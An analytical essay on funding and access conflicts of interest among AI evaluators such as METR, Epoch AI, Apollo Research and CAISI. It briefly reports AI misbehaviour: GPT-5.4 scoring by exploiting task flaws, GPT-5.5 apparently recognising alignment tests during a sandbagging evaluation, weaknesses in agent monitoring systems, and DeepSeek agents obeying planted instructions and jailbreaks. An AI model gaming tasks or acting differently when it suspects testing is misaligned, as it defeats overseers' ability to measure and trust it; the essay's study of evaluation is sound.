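The contract then determines what the evaluator will see and what it may publish. METR's terms have improved a good deal since its first pilots, when it was still part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. METR later said that those pilots should not count as audits, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. It also had not tested the final version of GPT-4.

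| METR's work | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|
| Pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Whether anyone outside the companies learned of the findings |
| Certain later evaluation reports | Approval of the report before publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Use of their private information, with a right to withdraw silently before approving it |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Publication of any non-public information, but not METR's right to disclose that redactions had occurred |

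Over these three years the companies gave up control of METR's conclusions, so a company can no longer suppress a finding just because it dislikes it. This is an improvement, but the companies still control much of the evidence, and that control can distort what readers learn.

METR let companies withdraw silently from its Frontier Risk Report, a condition that can make the industry look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator examines twelve companies and finds that six of them monitor their models badly. If three of those six withdraw, the published report covers nine companies, and a third of them have the problem instead of half, even though every sentence in the report is true. METR's report covered four companies, and if withdrawals really are silent, readers can't tell whether there was ever a fifth. METR presumably accepted this condition because companies would otherwise have been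 less willing to take part, and a report on four volunteers is more useful than no report.

Confidentiality rules also limit what evaluators can tell the public. METR sorts its information, including details of its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels ranging from public to restricted even within METR. Staff use animal codenames for unreleased models. They may comment on AI companies using only public information, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability, outside official communications. METR treats even confirming that it lacks access to a model as a possible leak. These precautions are reasonable for an organization that holds several rivals' secrets, and attackers did steal one of METR's access keys in 2026, though only for public models. But the rules also prevent some of the people who know most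 about AI companies' internal work from saying much about it in public.

A company can also influence a report by commenting on drafts. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR asked for more evidence, and Anthropic supplied it in writing and in conversation. This probably made both documents more accurate, but readers see only the objections that survived and cannot always tell whether any others were dropped because they were mistaken or to preserve good relations.

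Redaction is the last control before publication. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions in the Frontier Risk Report and omitted some weak criticisms. These choices affect criticism and praise differently, because a company will object to a weakly supported criticism but let equally weak praise pass. An evaluator that removes only the weak claims that someone contests will therefore publish a report that is slightly too favorable. It could correct for this by holding favorable claims to the same standard, even when no one objects to them.

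METR has sometimes judged whether redactions were appropriate, and it found those in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report justified on balance and accurately marked. But a company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a February 2026 report in which Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including its internal tests of AI research ability and a staff survey. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving the material out was appropriate. Rules on redaction should therefore also cover omitted evidence.

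### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

A study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research best illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of deep access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed its staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data, so Anthropic supplied both the evidence and much of the computing used to study it.

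In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information under the terms set out in the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

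Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could speed up other AI developers, is plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data covered stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. Any competitor would want to see that, but an outsider also needs this kind of data to check METR's conclusion.

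METR's main public estimate is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The published evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt, because other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's overall judgment of about 2 rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

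The redactions matter more because the redacted evidence is hard to interpret. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Someone with different assumptions might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

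Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, had criticized this situation in general terms six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra argued that companies seldom make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" seemed premature. On this view, an evaluator's good character cannot replace published evidence, because even honest experts have no agreed way to weigh what they see.

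Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but would rather have the redacted report than none. The access did add information. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could have claimed that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one sudden jump, and that the scores of Anthropic's internal models made that claim untenable. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material, which would at least let someone other than the company decide what stays secret.

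### Whether dependence has softened METR's findings

METR has published several conclusions critical of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It said Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, question wording and other problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

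METR criticized Anthropic in the May review, and within months Anthropic gave METR more access than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they use the company's equipment and internal tools. This is fairly good evidence that METR can criticize Anthropic and keep its access. It is weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic had publicly committed to outside assessment and would have been embarrassed to expel its best-known assessor after a bad review.

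A company can welcome an alarming finding about its own models. An estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before may worry regulators, but it would please investors. METR has also published weaknesses its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The companies had given the staff access to look for such weaknesses and could then fix them. METR's objections to Anthropic's own risk reports are better evidence of independence, because Anthropic gained much less from them.

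METR has publicly disagreed with a company on important points despite depending on access. The published record does not reveal how often METR has left out a fair criticism, and it cannot show whether METR would have been harsher if it had no access to lose.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. It is less clear whether people who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers meet the operational part, though they could hardly study the company as closely from elsewhere. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Having more evaluators lets them check each other's work, but also makes it easier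 for Anthropic to do without any one of them.

### What OpenAI asks of its evaluators

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook deals mainly with test methods. OpenAI wants evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which model version they tested, what tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for errors. The dispute over o3's FrontierMath score would have been much shorter if OpenAI had published all of this in December 2024.

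The playbook also asks evaluators to report any adjustments, which can change a result substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it estimated the length of the tasks the model could complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they take a human. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

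OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own software for coding agents. This request has a sound reason, because a tester with a clumsy setup can underestimate a model, which is dangerous if the question is whether the model could help a criminal. But it also means that the company under evaluation is helping to design the test. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible common setup for comparing different companies' coding agents, and a rival could reasonably object that OpenAI's models are likely to work better with it. Evaluators can address both concerns by running a second setup they choose themselves and publishing both scores.

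Access to a model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, is harder to replace. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test in 52 percent of these runs, compared with none in the control runs. It may have behaved well because it recognized the test. Without the traces, Apollo Research would have seen only the correct answers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research such access since GPT-5, and it decides whether to continue.

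The playbook contains no terms on payment or on who approves a draft. An evaluator could follow all its advice about methods and still work under a contract that lets OpenAI block the report.

### Payment in cash, in credits or not at all

Apollo Research takes the opposite position to METR and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until a better mechanism exists, and refuses work if the pay depends on the result. Beyond these fees, it takes no grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it recuses staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

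This policy has advantages. An evaluator that charges for its work does not need rich donors, and few organizations could raise as much in donations as METR. A fee for a defined piece of work is also easier for outsiders to understand than an open-ended supply of free tokens. The ban on other grants and investments is especially useful, because without it a company could pay an ordinary fee for a report and later reward a favorable one with a donation.

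The weakness lies in the next contract. Suppose a company pays a fee $F$ for each evaluation, and after each one there is a probability $r$ that it orders another. Winning the next contract is then worth $F/(1-r)$ on average, because further contracts may follow it. If a critical report lowers the chance of winning that contract by $d$, it costs the evaluator

$$\frac{d \times F}{1-r}$$

With $r$ at 80 percent and $d$ at 10 percentage points, the loss comes to half a fee. No clause ties the pay to the result, and the evaluator may never think about the loss, but criticism still costs it money. Having many clients reduces the damage from losing one, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. A pooled fund that companies pay into without choosing the evaluator would address the problem more directly.

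The same arithmetic applies to METR if $F$ is the value of a round of access instead of a fee, but METR has less to lose. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped working with METR, it could still pay its staff from donations and test models after their release. An evaluator that relied on fees from the same two companies might have to close. METR's policy therefore makes it easier to survive a dispute with a company, though disputes are just as hard to avoid. Apollo Research could fairly reply that METR depends on donors instead of clients, and that donors have views of their own.

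The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of AI companies, accepts computing credits from those companies but no cash. The case for this rule is that credits cannot pay rent or salaries, and that testing an advanced model at full price can be too expensive for a nonprofit. The objection, which also applies to METR's tokens, is that a nonprofit saves on salaries when it uses credits for work an analyst would otherwise do.

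AVERI and METR could largely meet this objection by using a company's free credits only to test that company's models, and paying the normal price for credits they use in other work. They could also publish the market value of the free credits they receive, so readers could compare it with a cash grant.

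## Foundations, individual donors and the AI shares they hold

METR can refuse AI companies' money because donors pay its staff, and Epoch AI also gets most of its funding from donations. Donors get much less in return than clients who commission work. OpenAI, for example, commissioned FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it received, while a foundation that makes a grant receives no product. If the grant is for general support, the organization may spend it on any part of its work.

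A grantmaker can still steer an organization's work, and so affect what the public knows, without commenting on a draft or altering a figure. Grants run out, so the organization has to think about what would persuade the funder to renew. A funder can earmark a grant for one project, which then goes ahead in place of others. It also decides which organizations get started. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is looking for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders, opens with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI." A founder who wanted to measure how often AI disappoints its business customers would probably have to look elsewhere for money.

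### Epoch AI's dependence on one funder

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Between June 2022 and October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with a stated amount.

| Donor | Listed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
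| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | No amount given | – |

One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for 45 percent of the total, but Coefficient Giving's share would still be 93 percent without that month's donations.

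The 96 percent figure leaves out gifts below $70,000, the Schmidt Sciences grant, and Epoch AI's income from contracts with companies and governments, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower. It is probably still well over half, because the share would fall to 50 percent only if the missing income came to about $45.6 million, nearly as much as all the listed donations together.

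Coefficient Giving made its main grants for general support in June 2022, April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026, so Epoch AI has needed a new one every 10 to 18 months. The cost of offending a repeat client can be worked out for a repeat donor too, and here the sums are much larger. Suppose that every grant were worth $22.7 million and that Coefficient Giving renewed with a probability of 80 percent. A finding that lowered the chance of the next renewal by a single percentage point would then cost Epoch AI, on average,

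$$\frac{0.01 \times 22.7}{1-0.8} \approx 1.1 \text{ million dollars}$$

This is more than Tallinn and Aschenbrenner gave combined. The grants have mostly grown, so there is no sign in them that Coefficient Giving has ever punished Epoch AI for a finding, but grant sizes can't show whether Epoch AI has avoided findings that might displease the funder. The latest grant equals nearly three years of funding at the rate of the previous 18 months, so it should ease the pressure to please the funder for a while, though Epoch AI presumably plans to grow.

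About 93 percent of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch AI was general support, which Epoch AI can spend on projects of its choice. The rest was $2.74 million for a public data center tracker, $600,000 for computing, and $70,000 for improving FrontierMath. Funding the tracker steered Epoch AI's work in a way most people would welcome, because the data are public and a verification body would want them. But a funder with other concerns might have paid for a study of AI's effect on wages instead.

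Coefficient Giving conceded in an October 2025 post that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it urged other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer, which quotes the post in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder.

METR names a much wider range of supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of these donors took offense, METR could turn to the others. But METR's website gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it whether one donor supplies most of the money. They can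 calculate Epoch AI's dependence on Coefficient Giving only because Epoch AI publishes the sums.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Most of Coefficient Giving's $7 billion has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

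Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. According to a New York Times report reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, the couple transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from a sale. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

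The transfer removed the couple's personal gain, but the money may still reach measurement organizations. If the unnamed nonprofit funds AI research, a higher price for Anthropic's shares means more money for the people who study Anthropic. That link would not exist if the nonprofit funded only hospitals. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case, but naming the nonprofit would largely settle the question.

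Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, has funded AI safety projects for years. Tallinn was also among Anthropic's first investors and became a billionaire through the company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn's investment company Metaplanet Holdings also held just under 9 percent of Faculty AI, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems for companies and governments. Tallinn has described a policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

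Tallinn's $600,000 gift to Epoch AI came from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor gives the money to the charity but can still recommend which causes receive it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR, distributes a large part of Tallinn's other giving. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but its wording of the ban for donors does not mention investors. An early investor may own far more of a company than almost any of its employees.

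Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a benchmark pilot in January 2025. Aschenbrenner runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on the course of AI, and has put almost all of his own net worth into it. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the fund had about $5.5 billion of exposure to US shares. Its earlier disclosures had included the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom and the power producers Vistra and Constellation Energy. (One of the fund's first investors was Nat Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot.)

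Aschenbrenner does not necessarily gain from news of fast AI progress. In the first quarter of 2026 his fund disclosed new put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on more than $1.5 billion of Nvidia stock and more than $2 billion of a semiconductor fund, according to Barchart. Such options can be a bet against a company or insurance for other holdings, and a filing does not show which. A few months later the fund "nearly blew up", according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). An investor like this may want prices to rise one quarter and fall the next, and profits most from learning a result before other investors do. The obvious safeguard is to keep all donors from seeing unpublished findings.

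Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has joined Anthropic himself (Fortune, 2025). He no longer works for the grantmaker, but people who worked together for years often keep similar views and the same friends.

### How much a donor's shares matter

Bass (2026) drew the harshest conclusion from such ties, alleging in a post on X that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, that METR depends on this money, and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no money from Anthropic, and its public list of funders names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, and a pooled fund could pass on money from either of them, but Bass does not show that METR depends on such indirect support. The argument would apply better to Epoch AI, which gets most of its donations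 from Coefficient Giving.

Even for Epoch AI, share prices create only a weak incentive. Suppose that all of Coefficient Giving's money came from Anthropic shares, which is certainly an exaggeration. If an Epoch AI report raised the share price by 1 percent, and Coefficient Giving spread the gain evenly over its grants, the next $22.7 million grant would grow by $227,000. Hardly any report could raise the price that much, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and 1 percent of that is $15 billion. A drop of one percentage point in the chance of renewal would cost Epoch AI about five times as much. Coefficient Giving's opinion of Epoch AI therefore matters much more to Epoch AI than the value of Coefficient Giving's shares.

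Moskovitz has also spoken against the interests of Anthropic's shareholders, telling the Times that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Both the statement and the split are hard to reconcile with the charge that this movement's donors simply serve Anthropic.

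In October 2026, Coefficient Giving committed to normally donating to a malaria charity any future shares it receives from its investments in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. The rule is sensible because a malaria charity publishes no findings about AI. But it applies to shares received in future, so it does not appear to cover the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved elsewhere.

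The link between AI share prices and donations is likely to grow stronger. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will be free to sell or donate most of theirs in spring 2027. Pollard also cites an estimate that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main vehicles for the new money. Coefficient Giving already supports other organizations that examine AI companies. One is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and relies on a $36 million Coefficient Giving grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on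 the AI IPOs*.

Pooled giving will make METR's ban harder to apply, because an Anthropic employee who cannot donate to METR could still donate to a fund that supports it. METR would then have to ask the fund where its money came from. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in it. A nonprofit whose donors hold Anthropic shares could formally meet this requirement while its budget depended on the share price.

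### Epoch AI's own shares

Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. It says any gains will increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". AI shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving Epoch AI more money when the public most needs to understand what is happening. Epoch AI would lose money if AI stalled, but its work would also be less urgent.

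The objection is that Epoch AI's figures on chips, data centers and AI progress interest investors, so publishing them may move the prices of shares it owns. Epoch AI does not state how much it holds. If it held $5 million in AI stocks and a report raised their price by 1 percent, it would gain $50,000, about 0.2 percent of its October grant. Researchers seem very unlikely to distort a finding for such a small gain.

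The AI shares Epoch AI holds harm its credibility more than its accuracy. They would be one of its easiest conflicts of interest to remove, because it could sell them without giving up any projects. It could keep some protection by buying a fund that tracks the whole stock market, which would still contain a good deal of Nvidia, but Epoch AI would not have chosen the stock itself. A fixed schedule for buying and selling would also prevent anyone from trading on unpublished results.

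Epoch AI probably needs its own portfolio as a hedge less than it used to. If AI booms, donors who own AI shares will become richer and can give more, which provides part of the same protection.

### Opposite accusations about what Epoch AI and its donors believe

Critics worried about alarmism argue that funders who fear AI will favor findings of fast progress, because such findings make the danger look near. Coefficient Giving openly holds that the world is unprepared. It can encourage alarming results without asking for them, by giving more to organizations whose research questions tend to produce them. Transformer notes that many organizations that monitor companies like Anthropic have staff who share a worldview with Anthropic's employees.

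Other critics think that measurement organizations are too helpful to AI companies. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI, including its benchmark work with OpenAI and its research on how models improve with scale. In 2025, its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with three other employees to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to automate work. In effect, donors who had supported Epoch AI out of fear of AI had helped train people who now wanted to speed up its use.

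The departure does not show that Epoch AI's earlier figures were slanted. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start the evaluator Apollo Research, so former staff have gone in opposite directions. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes this as the natural result of hiring people who disagree. He also said that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there. This is a more practical concern, because charitable donations may have paid for that work and Epoch AI would be bargaining over its value with former colleagues.

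Accusations of bias from both sides don't show that an organization's findings are about right, because both interests may bias a finding in the same direction. For example, a report of rapid progress can please both a donor who fears AI and an investor who owns shares in AI companies.

An organization's convictions can also lead it to publish less about AI progress. Soon after Epoch AI launched in 2022, a team member recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. The team member also thought people concerned about AI safety had generally become too secretive. Such omissions could make progress look slower than it was, the opposite of what critics of alarmism would expect.

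Epoch AI responds to such suspicions by saying that it shares most of its work publicly, takes no position on AI policy, and reports its findings without fitting them to a narrative. Publishing data protects well against biased calculations, because skeptics can change an assumption and see how much the result changes, but it does little to prevent bias in the choice of topics.

### Evidence that could distinguish the accusations

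Old estimates are the best place to look for bias. Companies sometimes reveal figures that a tracker had estimated, such as the computing power behind a model. If the tracker is unbiased, about half of its estimates should turn out too high and half too low. Out of 20 estimates, 15 or more would be too high by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Such a result would suggest a bias toward fast progress, but it could not show whether donors, clients or a mistake in the method caused it. The test also requires the estimates to be reasonably independent, because one wrong assumption can push all 20 in the same direction.

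To separate the influence of worried donors from that of AI companies, it helps to look at findings on which their interests differ.

| Finding | Donor who fears AI | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast and safeguards are failing | Supports the donor's view | Unwelcome |
| Progress is fast and safeguards are working | Weakens the donor's view | Welcome |
| Progress is slow | Weakens the donor's view | Unwelcome |

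An organization biased toward its donors would report failing safeguards too often, while one biased toward the companies would report them too rarely. Either bias would make it slow to report disappointing progress. METR studies safeguards as well as abilities, so its results can be used to distinguish the two biases. Epoch AI mostly measures progress, so its results are poorly suited to this.

Both organizations have published findings that make progress look less impressive, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath score for o3 and METR's lowered estimate for GPT-5.4. These cases are evidence against a crude bias toward showing fast progress, but there are only a few of them. A check of all the figures that either organization has later been able to compare with the truth would be much more convincing.

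Detecting bias in the choice of topics requires different evidence. With applicants' consent, Coefficient Giving could publish short descriptions of the measurement projects it turns down, so that outsiders could see whether it rejects projects likely to find slow progress more often than others. A donor who thinks the danger is exaggerated could pay a second team to work on the same questions. If the two teams agreed on the figures, beliefs shared between a team and its funder would be a poor explanation for the result.

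## Government funding and national interests

Public funding is largely neutral for someone choosing between two American models, because a government institute does not have to win its next contract from OpenAI or persuade a foundation to renew a grant. It is less neutral between rival states. When an American institute measures a Chinese model, its funder is a government that competes with China, promotes the American companies selling the alternative, and is a likely party to any agreement that would use the result.

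### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose mission includes promoting American industrial competitiveness. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and gave it added duties well beyond measurement. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, CAISI is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

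CAISI has a budget of about $11 million for fiscal year 2026. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is still less than half of what METR raised in six months. The government has stated a conflict of interest in its budget request, whereas outsiders usually have to infer one from grants and shareholdings. The administration says the increase will support "global adoption of American AI" and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $5 million of the increase would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that protects free speech and American values.

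The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the British government launched in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. Britain has few leading AI developers of its own, apart from London-based Google DeepMind, so it has a smaller commercial stake than the United States in how Chinese models score.

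### Government contracts with nonprofits and companies

The European AI Office pays METR to advise on methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. The office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and many of the companies subject to them are American. METR therefore depends on the voluntary cooperation of companies that it is helping a regulator examine. The contract is small, so the money is unlikely to sway METR's findings, but a company that resents European regulation could share less with METR because of this work.

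Epoch AI has advised British and EU officials and studied generations of AI chips for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder. It says it might estimate how many developers a regulation based on training compute would affect. A government that has already announced a compute threshold would have a strong interest in that estimate.

Nonprofits have one clear advantage over government institutes: a minister who dislikes a finding can tell an institute's staff to stop publishing, but can stop a nonprofit only if its contract with the government allows it.

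Governments also work with companies. CAISI and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's head of policy argued that governments need tests that models have never been exposed to. This is sound advice, but it also favors Scale's business. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a government-backed benchmark can still involve a company's conflict of interest.

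### Chinese state-backed evaluators

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which both regulates and promotes Chinese industry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also have state backing. They run the evaluation platforms OpenCompass and FlagEval, respectively, which have ranked American models alongside Chinese ones. Both organizations also build AI models, a conflict of interest that CAISI does not have. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in 2025, so it would be unlikely to accept BAAI's figures in a dispute with China.

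Chinese authorities have started building a national safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). American and Chinese evaluators may disagree about what counts as a failure. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese examiner could pass an answer that CAISI counts as censorship, even if both report their results honestly.

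### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in material they read. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with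 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, however, described its results as preliminary and said that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

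CAISI's own numbers also support a narrower claim than Lutnick's. In a table of eight benchmarks that CAISI published that December, only GPT-5 among the American models beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight. DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of them and gpt-oss on six.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the sharpest criticism, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes open models without the usual refusals and so has an interest in the dispute too. Hartford objects that outsiders cannot repeat tests on private benchmarks, which is true, though secrecy has the same advantage here as with FrontierMath. Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, so readers cannot tell whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is open, but one model gives little basis for comparison.

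Hartford's best point is that CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias. A test built from one government's talking points cannot detect bias toward anyone else's. These objections all concern the choice of questions and comparisons, and none shows that a number was wrong.

### Four later evaluations

CAISI's later results were more mixed, and some favored the Chinese models.

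| Published | Chinese model | Comparison with American models | Result more favorable to the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind leading models on software and cybersecurity tasks | Relatively uncensored in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a model released 6 months earlier | Resisted every publicly available hijacking attack CAISI tried |
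| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack once in ten attempts |

The estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much depends on method. CAISI (2026) used a statistical model from educational testing, which assigns each AI model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

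$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

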